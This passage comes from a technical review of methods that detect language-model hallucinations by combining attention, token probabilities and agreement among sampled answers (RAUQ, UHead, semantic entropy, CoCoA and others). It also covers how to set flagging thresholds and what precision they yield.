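Attention helps on its own, but passing confidence on to later tokens helps only when it is scaled by attention. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full formula had a mean PRR of 0.413, compared with 0.370 for perplexity. Using attention without passing confidence on gave 0.388. Passing confidence on to every later token without scaling it by attention gave 0.330, which is worse than not passing it on at all.

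RAUQ needs different settings for instruction-tuned models, which most people use. It replaces the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of the next-token distribution and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9. At an attention weight of 0.7, each step then passes on only 7% of a change in confidence, so little of the original idea remains. On GPT-OSS 20B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy.

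Results with the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, were also mixed. RAUQ performed best on translation. The paper calls it second-best on questions, but in the paper's table it ranks ninth of fifteen, with a PRR of 0.360, slightly behind MSP at 0.364. The highest PRR was 0.385, so the differences are small, but the results for this model give no evidence that the attention signal improves on MSP for questions.

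With Llama 3.1 8B, MSP's PRR on XSum was 0.31 in the RAUQ paper, compared with −0.13 in the earlier tests of the hybrid score. The RAUQ paper grades each summary by how well the source article supports it, so MSP's earlier failure may have come largely from how the summaries were graded.

### Pre-trained uncertainty heads

TAD and RAUQ produce one score for an entire answer, but error propagation is most harmful when a reader relies on a single later claim. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) train a small network, called an uncertainty head or UHead, to score individual claims. The UHead is added to the language model and is not one of its attention heads. The model's own parameters stay frozen, so the text it writes doesn't change.

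UHead processes a claim as follows:

1. For each token, it collects the attention weights on a few preceding tokens, from all layers and heads, and the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
2. A linear layer compresses these numbers, and UHead adds a learned marker to the tokens that belong to the claim.
3. A transformer with one or two layers processes the whole sequence, so information from earlier tokens can affect the claim's score.
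4. UHead averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a small classifier converts the average into a probability $u_c$ that the claim is false.

The third step lets the score for France depend on the low probability of Lyon, even if several sentences separate them. In a generated text about Madonna's awards, UHead scored an invented figure of 20 Grammy Awards at 0.91 and the Golden Globe in the same sentence at 0.31.

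Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[v\ln u_c + (1-v)\ln(1-u_c)\big]$$

averaged over the claims, with $v=1$ for a false claim and $v=0$ for a supported one. Shelmanov and colleagues had each language model answer 3,300 requests for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or unknown. This produced 68,241 claims for Mistral 7B and cost about $100 per model.

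GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels on 97% of a sample of English claims, but on only 83% of German claims. Since 19% of the German claims were false, labelling every one as supported would have been right 81% of the time, so the German results below rely on weak labels.

The table shows the PR-AUC for Mistral 7B Instruct. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was usually the best score that needs no training. The third column gives the best of three other trained detectors: SAPLMA, Factoscope and Lookback Lens. All the trained methods used only biographies as training data.

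| Topic | Random | CCP | Best other trained detector | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Historical events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

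UHead did better than CCP on every topic. Its values are lower outside biographies partly because false claims are rarer there, as the random column shows. On films, for example, it reached nearly five times the random value, compared with just over twice on biographies. UHead's results are closer to those of other trained detectors, and the differences on cities and landmarks are within the margin of error.

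The new topics still resemble the training data, because all the prompts ask for a description of something famous. The advantage was much smaller on question answering, which differs more from the training data. UHead scored 0.36 on SciQ, compared with 0.31 for CCP, and 0.42 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.41 for perplexity. On MedQUAD it scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.561 for the plain probability of the claim. Shelmanov and colleagues leave summaries and translations to future work.

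To test other languages, they trained a UHead for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and applied it to biographies in three other languages.

| Language | Random | Best untrained score | Best other trained detector | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

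UHead transfers across languages, perhaps because attention weights and probabilities carry less information about the wording than hidden states do. Tests with different inputs support this explanation. On held-out biographies for Mistral, attention and probabilities together scored 0.642, and adding hidden states lowered the score to 0.589. Models that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data.

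With the same inputs, a linear model reached 0.556, a simple neural network 0.626 and UHead's transformer 0.642, so most of the gain over the linear model doesn't require combining information across tokens. Using 128 of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads matched the results of the full set, which fits RAUQ's assumption that a minority of heads carry the useful signal.

Each UHead is built for one language model. When Shelmanov and colleagues trained Gemma's head on text written by Mistral instead of Gemma, its PR-AUC on English biographies fell from 0.461 to 0.435. That was still much better than CCP's 0.307, but they advise generating new training data for each model. They have also released trained heads for several Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, so users of those models don't need to collect labels.

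### What the methods need in practice

| | TAD | RAUQ | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit it scores | Whole answer | Whole answer | Single claim |
| Labels | Graded answers, preferably for each task | None for a new task | Claims marked true or false |
| Internal access | Attention weights and token probabilities | Attention weights and token probabilities | Attention weights and token probabilities |
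| Extra answers from the model | None | None | None |
| Added computing time | 5% | 0.3% | 4.9%, plus splitting the text into claims |

Like the hybrids with SATRMD, all three methods need far less computation than sampling several answers. The main obstacle is that they need attention weights, which, like hidden states, are usually unavailable when a company offers a model only through an API. Many fast implementations of attention never store these weights, so an operator may have to change how the model runs.

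How much labeled training data helps depends on how closely it matches the data the method is applied to. The RAUQ paper compares RAUQ with trained methods on ten datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. The "left out" column shows the results when the trained methods learned from all the other datasets.

| Score | Mean PRR, trained on the same dataset | Mean PRR, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
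| Sheeps | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| RAUQ | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity | 0.385 | 0.385 |

TAD is clearly better when its training data come from the same source as the test data, but on a new dataset it scores well below perplexity. Adding different tasks to the training data seems to have made it worse. Its average on five question sets fell from 0.434 after training only on other questions to 0.309 after training on summaries and translations as well. Varied training data don't guarantee a more general detector, at least with a linear regression.

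The comparison in the middle column isn't entirely fair, because the trained methods' results are identical to those in the TAD paper, while the untrained methods' scores come from new runs. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, perplexity's PRR was 0.08 in the TAD paper and 0.43 in the RAUQ paper. RAUQ's PRR on that dataset is 0.45 in the main results but between 0.16 and 0.19 in two supplementary tests. Using the lower values would reduce RAUQ's mean only to about 0.40, still far ahead of TAD on left-out datasets.

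TAD looks like the better choice for an operator who gets a steady stream of similar requests and can grade the answers. RAUQ makes more sense when the requests vary or nobody can grade the answers. UHead suits long factual texts in which a reader needs to know which statements to check. Shelmanov and colleagues didn't compare UHead with TAD or RAUQ, and a PR-AUC for claims isn't comparable to a PRR for answers.

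### Predicting errors without separating their causes

None of the three methods separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. TAD and UHead, like SATRMD, learn from labels that don't record the cause of an error, so they estimate something closer to total uncertainty.

RAUQ combines token probability with attention and uses no labels. Token probability might capture aleatoric uncertainty and attention epistemic uncertainty, but the evidence shows only that attention correlates with errors. The RAUQ paper suggests that a model that hallucinates relies more on general expectations about a topic and less on the immediate context, which would explain the drop in attention and fit a lack of knowledge. Comparing questions the model can't answer with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a city on the Danube, would test this. If attention dropped only for the questions the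 model can't answer, it would help to tell missing knowledge from harmless ambiguity.

High RAUQ uncertainty scores reliably flagged errors on TruthfulQA, where 95% of the 20 answers with the highest scores were wrong. But half of the 20 answers with the lowest scores were also wrong, and most of those repeated common misconceptions. Shelmanov and colleagues expect UHead to have the same weakness if a model has learned misinformation.

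## Combining a model's confidence with agreement among its answers

Attention weights and hidden states are often unavailable, but anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question several times. If its answers give 1874, 1881 and 1869 as the year a botanist died, they are probably unreliable. A second large family of hybrid methods combines this kind of disagreement with the probability of the answer's tokens.

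### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, write the simplest version, for $N$ answers in $K$ groups, as

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p(C_k)\,\ln \hat p(C_k), \qquad \hat p(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

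where $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. Suppose the five answers are "1874", "in 1874", "She died in 1874", "1881" and "It was 1881". They form two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If every wording counted as a different answer, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61.

The result depends on how the software forms the groups. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, puts two answers in the same group only if a natural language inference model finds that each entails the other. "She died in Ghent in 1874" entails "She died in 1874", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the two answers would go in separate groups.

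*OpenHalDet* also weights each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally, so this version of semantic entropy is already a hybrid of token probability and agreement. If the three answers with 1874 have a combined probability of 0.30 and the two with 1881 have 0.10, the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and semantic entropy falls to 0.56.

All the samples come from one model with fixed parameters, so semantic entropy reflects only how widely that model spreads its probability over meanings, which makes it an aleatoric score in the Bayesian sense. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.95, all five of five samples will repeat the error 77% of the time. They then form a single group, and semantic entropy is zero.

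Such cases are common. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY sampled ten or more answers per question from four models on seven datasets. Among questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

Some of these failures come from the grouping rather than from the model repeating itself. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, which can easily put two summaries with different figures in the same group. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.49 on the financial summaries, about chance. A score computed from the same similarities without any grouping reached 0.75, so the answers must have differed in informative ways.

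Like MSP, semantic entropy can be high when a question has several right answers. One AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

### CoCoA

Semantic entropy belongs to the question rather than to the answer. It is 0.67 in the botanist example whether the system shows the user 1874 or 1881. CoCoA, short for "confidence and consistency-based approaches", instead compares the answer the user will see with the samples. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, derive it from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing the output with the lowest expected loss when compared with the other outputs the model might have produced:

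$$R(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(y' \mid x)}\big[r(y, y')\big]$$

Different choices of the loss $r$ lead to different uncertainty scores. If the loss is 1 whenever two texts differ and 0 when they are identical, the risk is $1 - P(y \mid x)$, which is MSP. If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ measures similarity in meaning from 0 to 1, the risk is the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. CoCoA multiplies this second loss by an uncertainty score $u(y \mid x)$ for the answer itself. Because $u$ doesn't depend on the sampled text $y'$, it can move outside the expectation, and with $M$ samples the score becomes

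$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}}(x) = u(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\big)$$

For $u$, Vashurin and colleagues use mean token entropy, the logarithmic form of MSP or the logarithm of perplexity. The similarity comes from a smaller neural network trained on human judgements of sentence pairs.

In the botanist example, suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0.25 if they give different years. The table shows the scores for the two answers the system might give.

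| Answer shown | Probability | $-\ln P$ | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1881 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The second answer gets a higher score because it is less probable and only two of the five samples support it. The score would be misleading here, since 1881 is the right year. Minimum Bayes risk measures loss against the model's own answers, not the correct answer, so a wrong answer that most samples agree on can get a low score.

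The derivation also doesn't show that multiplying is the best way to combine the two signals. A loss of $u + (1 - s)$ would lead just as directly to a sum, so the case for the product has to come from experiments.

Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on four question sets, two translation sets and XSum. The table shows their PRR values for rejection rates up to 50%, averaged over the three models.

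| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| CoCoA with MSP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA Light with MSP | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

CoCoA outperformed both of the scores it combines, MSP and dissimilarity, on every task. The gain over MSP was largest in translation, where a sentence has many good translations and the probability of any one of them is a weak indicator of its quality. In summarization, dissimilarity was a poor score by itself but still improved MSP when the two were combined.

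Vashurin and colleagues report no error bars. They argue that three models and seven datasets amount to 21 independent runs, but the runs are not fully independent because the models answered the same questions, and none of them measures how much the scores would change with a new set of samples. The improvement in translation is large and consistent enough to be convincing, but the 0.04 gain on question answering is less certain.

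On the multiple-choice test MMLU, sampling made the score slightly worse. With GPT-4o as the grader, MSP alone beat CoCoA with MSP on all three models, for example by 0.469 to 0.449 with Llama. MSP alone also won with the larger Gemma 3 12B, by 0.630 to 0.617, when graded by accuracy. The answers are single letters, so a letter's probability is already the expected share of samples that will agree with it, and a handful of samples estimates that share less precisely.

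### When one signal is near zero

CoCoA multiplies its two signals, so a small value of one can cancel a large value of the other. HUQ averages ranks instead, so a low rank on one signal doesn't cancel a high rank on the other. The table compares the two methods on four invented answers, using log-perplexity as the confidence signal, assumed ranks among 100 reference answers, and a HUQ weight $\alpha$ of 0.5.

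| Answer | Log-perplexity (rank) | Dissimilarity (rank) | Product | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | 0.60 (80) | 0.50 (80) | 0.300 | 80 |
| Unusual wording, samples agree | 0.90 (95) | 0.02 (5) | 0.018 | 50 |
| Predictable tokens, samples disagree | 0.03 (5) | 0.60 (90) | 0.018 | 47.5 |
| Both signals moderate | 0.25 (40) | 0.20 (40) | 0.050 | 40 |

The product places the moderate answer second, while the average of ranks places it last. Whether the product is right depends on why one signal is low. If an answer has unusual wording but every sample makes the same claim, low token probability is probably harmless, and CoCoA is right to discount it. But if the model repeats an error across samples and assigns its tokens low probability, that low probability is the only warning, and CoCoA discards it. When all the samples match the answer exactly, the score is zero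 however improbable the answer was.

The third row could be a long invented biography. If it has 100 tokens with an average probability of about 0.97, its log-perplexity is only 0.03, but the whole text has a probability of about 0.05, so other samples may describe a quite different life. That disagreement is strong evidence of fabrication, but multiplying it by 0.03 makes the combined score small. With MSP, high confidence and wide disagreement can occur together only by chance if the samples come from the distribution that MSP uses, because an answer with a probability of 0.98 will match about 98% of the samples word for word.

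Multiplying the two signals, as CoCoA does, has the advantage of needing no tuning. Doubling all the values of one signal doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so CoCoA doesn't need the reference set and weight that HUQ requires, or graded examples to choose the weight.

Vashurin and colleagues compared the product with a sum but not with a mix of ranks. Averaged over all models and datasets, the product with MSP had a PRR of 0.47 and the sum 0.41, while with perplexity both had 0.46. They report that multiplying works better because a sum understates the interaction between the two signals, but their results suggest a simpler reason, which is that the signals differ in scale. The logarithm of a long text's probability can easily reach −20, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so a sum with MSP ranks long answers almost entirely by MSP. Log-perplexity is closer in scale to dissimilarity,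 which would explain why the sum does as well as the product with perplexity.

The sum of dissimilarity and mean token entropy had a PRR of −0.33 on XSum with Llama, although entropy alone had 0.36 and dissimilarity alone was close to zero. The most likely cause is a reversed sign in the software, so this comparison shouldn't count as evidence for multiplying the two scores instead of adding them.

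CoCoA also did slightly better by comparing the samples with the answer shown than by comparing them with one another. Replacing its second factor with the average dissimilarity between all pairs of samples lowered the mean PRR with MSP from 0.47 to 0.46.

### Weighted averages and vectors

Another way to combine signals of different kinds is to convert them to a common scale and learn a weight for each. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) does this with UQLM, a software toolkit from CVS Health. UQLM expresses every signal as a confidence value between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights tuned on graded answers. The signals can include agreement among samples, token probabilities and a language model's judgment of the answer.

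Semantic entropy, for instance, becomes

$$\mathrm{NSN} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\ln(m+1)}$$

for one original answer and $m$ further samples. For the five answers about the botanist, this is 1 − 0.67/1.61, or 0.58. The average token probability of "1874", as a geometric mean, is 0.44. With equal weights the combined confidence is 0.51. If all five answers had said 1874, it would rise only to 0.72, because the doubt about the tokens still counts. CoCoA would have given no uncertainty at all.

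Bouchard and Chauhan found that the tuned average typically did better than each of its components on question answering, and that scores based on samples or token probabilities consistently beat language-model judges. The individual scores' rankings varied widely between datasets, which is a good reason to tune the weights for each use. Chauhan and Bouchard's later work with trained classifiers is a more flexible version of the same idea.

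Tuning the weights requires graded answers. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) avoids weights by keeping each answer's scores as a vector and ordering the vectors. Vectors have no natural order. For example, if one answer has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.5 and 0.5, neither is clearly more uncertain.

VecUQ-OT ranks uncertainty scores using optimal transport, the problem of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. With a single score and squared distance as the cost, the solution is ordinary ranking. For example, scores of 2, 5 and 90 are matched in order to reference points at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With several scores, the same calculation produces a joint ranking that accounts for how the scores vary together, whereas HUQ ranks each score separately.

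The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the vector of scores for a set of ordinary inputs, which need no labels, and rescale each score.
2. Choose reference points $\tilde s_j$ spread over a simple region that starts at zero in every direction.
3. Find a low-cost way to move the score vectors onto the reference points. A smoothing term with strength $\epsilon$ lets one vector be split between several points.
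4. Map a new vector $s$ to a weighted average of the reference points and use the distance of the result from zero as the uncertainty score.

The last step computes

$$\hat R(s) = \sum_j w_j(s)\,\tilde s_j, \qquad w_j(s) \propto v_j\, e^{-\lVert s-\tilde s_j\rVert^2/\epsilon}$$

where the factors $v_j$ come from step 3. Measuring distance from zero makes a single high score count for more than it does in CoCoA. If the map sends two answers to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their distances are 0.91 and 0.71, so the lopsided one is more uncertain. Their products would be 0.09 and 0.25, the opposite order, and their averages would be equal.

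The map makes very unusual inputs look ordinary, though these are the inputs for which an epistemic score should be most useful. A weighted average can't lie outside the reference points, and for a very unusual input the weights become nearly equal apart from $v_j$, so the input lands near the middle. Kotelevskii and colleagues counter this by adding artificial vectors at the corners of a box that extends to five times the highest score seen in each direction. This requires 3 artificial vectors for two scores and 1,023 for ten.

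In the paper's introductory example, the highest class probability was good only at finding misclassified inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance was good only at finding out-of-distribution ones. The combination did well at both. But without labels, the method cannot identify a score that is useless for the task, and its symmetrical reference points treat all the scores alike. It suits an operator who expects several kinds of failure but has no labeled examples of any.

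### Pooling token confidence over samples

Once a system has generated several samples, it can use the token probabilities of all of them, whereas CoCoA uses only those of the answer shown. Pawar and colleagues use the probabilities of all the samples, with models available only through an API. They call their methods black-box, but the API has to return token probabilities, which Bouchard and Chauhan would class as white-box access.

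Their simplest score, TopK, needs no training:

$$U_{\mathrm{TopK}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\bar\ell_i\big)$$

$H_i$ is the average entropy over the few most likely tokens that the API returns at each step of answer $i$, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the answer's average log-probability. The first term can stay high even when all the samples agree, so it may catch some errors that semantic entropy misses.

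Pawar and colleagues also trained two combinations on labelled answers. Gated uses semantic entropy when the answers form at least two groups, and otherwise a classifier that uses only token features. Stacked uses a single classifier with both kinds of feature for all questions. The table shows their ROC-AUC with GPT-5.4 on six of the datasets, using one variant of each trained method.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA with MSP | Gated | Stacked |
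|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

TopK did well here even though GPT-5.4's API listed only one token per step, which makes the entropy term zero and leaves only the variation in confidence between samples. If the model repeats a wrong answer word for word, that variation also disappears, so in this setting TopK would miss the error, as semantic entropy does.

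Even with the entropy term, the pooled signal is far from reliable for consistent errors. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56% of those the model hallucinated on had a lower TopK score than the typical question it answered correctly, depending on the dataset. An uninformative score would give 50%.

Gated does not put the scores from its two branches on the same scale, so the order of answers from different branches is partly arbitrary. For ten answers split nine to one, uncorrected semantic entropy is 0.33, while the classifier's output for a consistent answer can be anything from 0 to 1. Using ranks, as HUQ does, would avoid this problem.

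Across all models and datasets, Stacked had or tied for the best result in 11 of 26 comparisons, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. Stacked's ROC-AUC was within 0.05 of the best in 20 of the 26. This slightly overstates Stacked's performance, because the count uses the best of its three variants, while TopK has only one. Each dataset contains at most 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlaps with at least one other method's. Pawar and colleagues trained and tested Stacked on the same datasets, so its results on new tasks could be worse.

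### What sampling costs

Drawing ten samples in addition to the main answer means generating eleven answers instead of one, and comparing them adds more work. CoCoA needs ten comparisons, while grouping ten answers by two-way entailment takes up to 90. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Using fewer samples saves money but makes it more likely that an alternative answer is missed. If a model gives an alternative answer a probability of 0.2, five samples will all miss it 33% of the time and ten samples 11% of the time. But adding samples doesn't always improve detection. Pawar and colleagues tried between three and 20 samples and found that ten gave the highest average ROC-AUC on the text datasets, though the best number varied. Raising the temperature, which makes the samples more varied, helped Stacked on HotpotQA but lowered its ROC-AUC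 on AmbigQA from 0.70 to 0.46.

CoCoA Light needs no sampling during use. Instead, a small network learns to predict the average dissimilarity from the model's hidden states. It is trained on sampled answers to about 1,500 to 10,000 unlabelled prompts per dataset. In the main tests, CoCoA Light's PRR was only 0.01 or 0.02 lower than CoCoA's. But the method needs access to hidden states, and its training prompts came from the same datasets as the test questions.

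*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that CoCoA may require too much computation where speed is critical, but calls it a strong upper bound on what scores computed after generation can achieve. Plain MSP did better than CoCoA on MMLU with no extra computation, which contradicts the upper-bound claim.

Sampling is easiest to justify for translations and other texts with many acceptable wordings, or when the API returns no token probabilities and agreement is the only signal available. It is hard to justify for one-letter answers. For tasks between these extremes, the decision depends on the cost of a mistake or a needless check. For example, if an answer costs one cent and a librarian's check costs two dollars, ten more samples add ten cents per answer, so sampling saves money once it prevents more than one check in every 20 answers.

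A system can also skip sampling when the answer's probability is already high. With MSP as the confidence signal, the expected dissimilarity can't exceed $1 - P(y \mid x)$, so an answer with a probability of 0.95 has an expected CoCoA score of at most 0.003. Sampling would hardly change its place in the ranking, so the system can use that computation for less certain answers.

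## Turning scores into hallucination flags

PRR and ROC-AUC measure how well a score orders a whole set of answers. A system in use usually handles one answer at a time, so it needs a fixed threshold above which it flags an answer as a possible hallucination. Operators can set one in four steps:

1. Choose the unit to flag: a token, a span of text, a claim or a whole answer.
2. Collect a calibration set of outputs like those the system will produce in use, and label each one as sound or hallucinated.
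3. Pick the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of misses or false alarms on this set.
4. Measure both rates on new labelled outputs without moving the threshold.

The last step guards against overfitting the threshold to the calibration set. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), for example, picks one threshold per detector on separate validation data and freezes it before the main test.

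An error rate measured on one unit of text, such as a claim, doesn't carry over to another, such as a whole biography. If a biography contains 30 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, 45% of biographies contain at least one false claim. A detector that flags 5% of true claims will flag at least one claim in 79% of biographies that have no false claims. That may be acceptable if the flags only guide a reader, as with the uncertainty heads that MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* describes, or with HUQ-SATRMD applied to claims, but the detector would be useless in a system that withholds the whole biography after a single flag.

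The right threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is hallucinated, $C_{\text{check}}$ the cost of having a person check it and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of showing a hallucination. If the check always finds the error, it pays to flag the answer when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If checking an answer costs $2 and missing a hallucination costs $40, the system should flag every answer with more than a 5% probability of being hallucinated. To apply this rule, the operator first has to convert raw scores into probabilities, for instance by sorting graded answers into bins by score. The cost of a miss can also vary between answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) notes that a mistake about a polyp can lead directly to harm, while a misnamed anatomical landmark is less immediately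 dangerous.

### How the hallucination rate affects precision

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hallucinations. Its threshold flags 70% of the hallucinations and 15% of the other answers. That makes 70 true flags and 135 false ones, so only about 34% of the flagged answers are hallucinations. This share is called the precision.

If the scores of sound and hallucinated answers follow bell curves with equal spread, this detector's ROC-AUC is about 0.87, which is higher than most of the results in the earlier sections. Its precision is low because there are nine times as many sound answers as hallucinated ones, and so more answers to flag by mistake. The table shows the same detector at other hallucination rates.

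| Hallucinations per 1,000 answers | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 149 | 4% |
| 100 | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| 500 | 350 | 75 | 82% |

A weak detector can have high precision on a hard test. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a detector with a ROC-AUC of only 0.69 flagged 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, yet its precision was 85% because wrong answers outnumbered right ones three to one. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of 18%.

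The endoscopy benchmark paper recommends catching 80% of hallucinations. It predicts that its best detector, ReXTrust, will have acceptable precision at that level because ReXTrust's ROC-AUC is about 0.80 or higher on all five models. This seems optimistic where the ROC-AUC is near 0.80. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 has to flag 36% of sound answers to catch 80% of hallucinations. If one answer in ten were hallucinated, only a fifth of the flags would be right.

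Flags can be useful even when their precision is low. In the example with 1,000 answers, a person who checks the 205 flagged answers finds 70 hallucinations, while 205 answers picked at random would contain about 21. If the system withholds all the flagged answers, the hallucination rate among the rest falls from 10% to 3.8%. Whether flagging is worth 135 unnecessary checks depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a hallucination does.

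The threshold is also harder to set reliably when hallucinations are rare. A calibration set of 500 answers with a 10% hallucination rate contains only 50 hallucinations. A threshold that catches 70% of those could easily catch from 57% to 83% of new ones. The false-alarm rate is more certain, at roughly 12% to 18%, because it is estimated from the other 450 answers.

### Why a good ranking can have a bad threshold

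If every score rises by the same amount, PRR and ROC-AUC don't change, but a fixed threshold flags more answers. In the example, a rise of half a standard deviation would increase the false alarms from 135 to 266 and the hallucinations caught from 70 to 85, so precision would fall from 34% to 24%. A prompt change that makes answers longer could raise MSP scores in this way. Benchmarks that mainly use ROC-AUC, such as *OpenHalDet*, don't show how much such a rise would affect a fixed threshold.

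Rank-based scores such as HUQ need a stored reference set. If a system ranked each day's answers only against one another and flagged the top 20%, it would flag 20% whether the day had no hallucinations or half the answers were wrong. Ranking new answers against a fixed set avoids this. However, every answer whose raw score exceeds all the reference scores gets the same top rank, so after a large shift in the scores, the ranks may hardly separate the new answers. Replacing the reference set changes what each rank means, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

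Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds carry over to new data. They tested 19 uncertainty scores on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. For each score, they used 500 graded answers to find thresholds for target recalls (shares of hallucinations caught) from 0 to 1. They then applied the thresholds to 1,000 TriviaQA answers and averaged the gap between target and actual recall. The table shows this average gap for some of the scores, with thresholds calibrated on TriviaQA itself, on Natural Questions (another set of factual questions) and on GSM8K (school mathematics).

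| Score | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Natural Questions | Llama: GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
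| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

MARS averages log-probabilities with more weight on the tokens that matter to the answer. LARS is a small network trained on graded answers. For P(True), the model classifies its own answer as true or false, and for stated confidence it outputs a number between 0 and 1.

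With Llama, nearly all the scores had a gap below 0.05 when the calibration questions came from TriviaQA, so thresholds work reasonably well on familiar data. Thresholds set on mathematics questions worked much less well on trivia. LARS had a gap of 0.289 with GPT-4o mini, so an operator who aimed to catch 70% of hallucinations might catch about 40% or nearly all of them. Stated confidence did badly even on familiar data, perhaps because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

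Semantic entropy, MARS and the two versions of eccentricity, which measures disagreement among samples, had gaps below 0.10 in every setting. A small gap doesn't make a score a good detector, because even random scores would have a stable threshold if they were drawn from the same distribution on every dataset.

A user's prompt can also make the scores less reliable. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation made several worse at ranking answers, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected.

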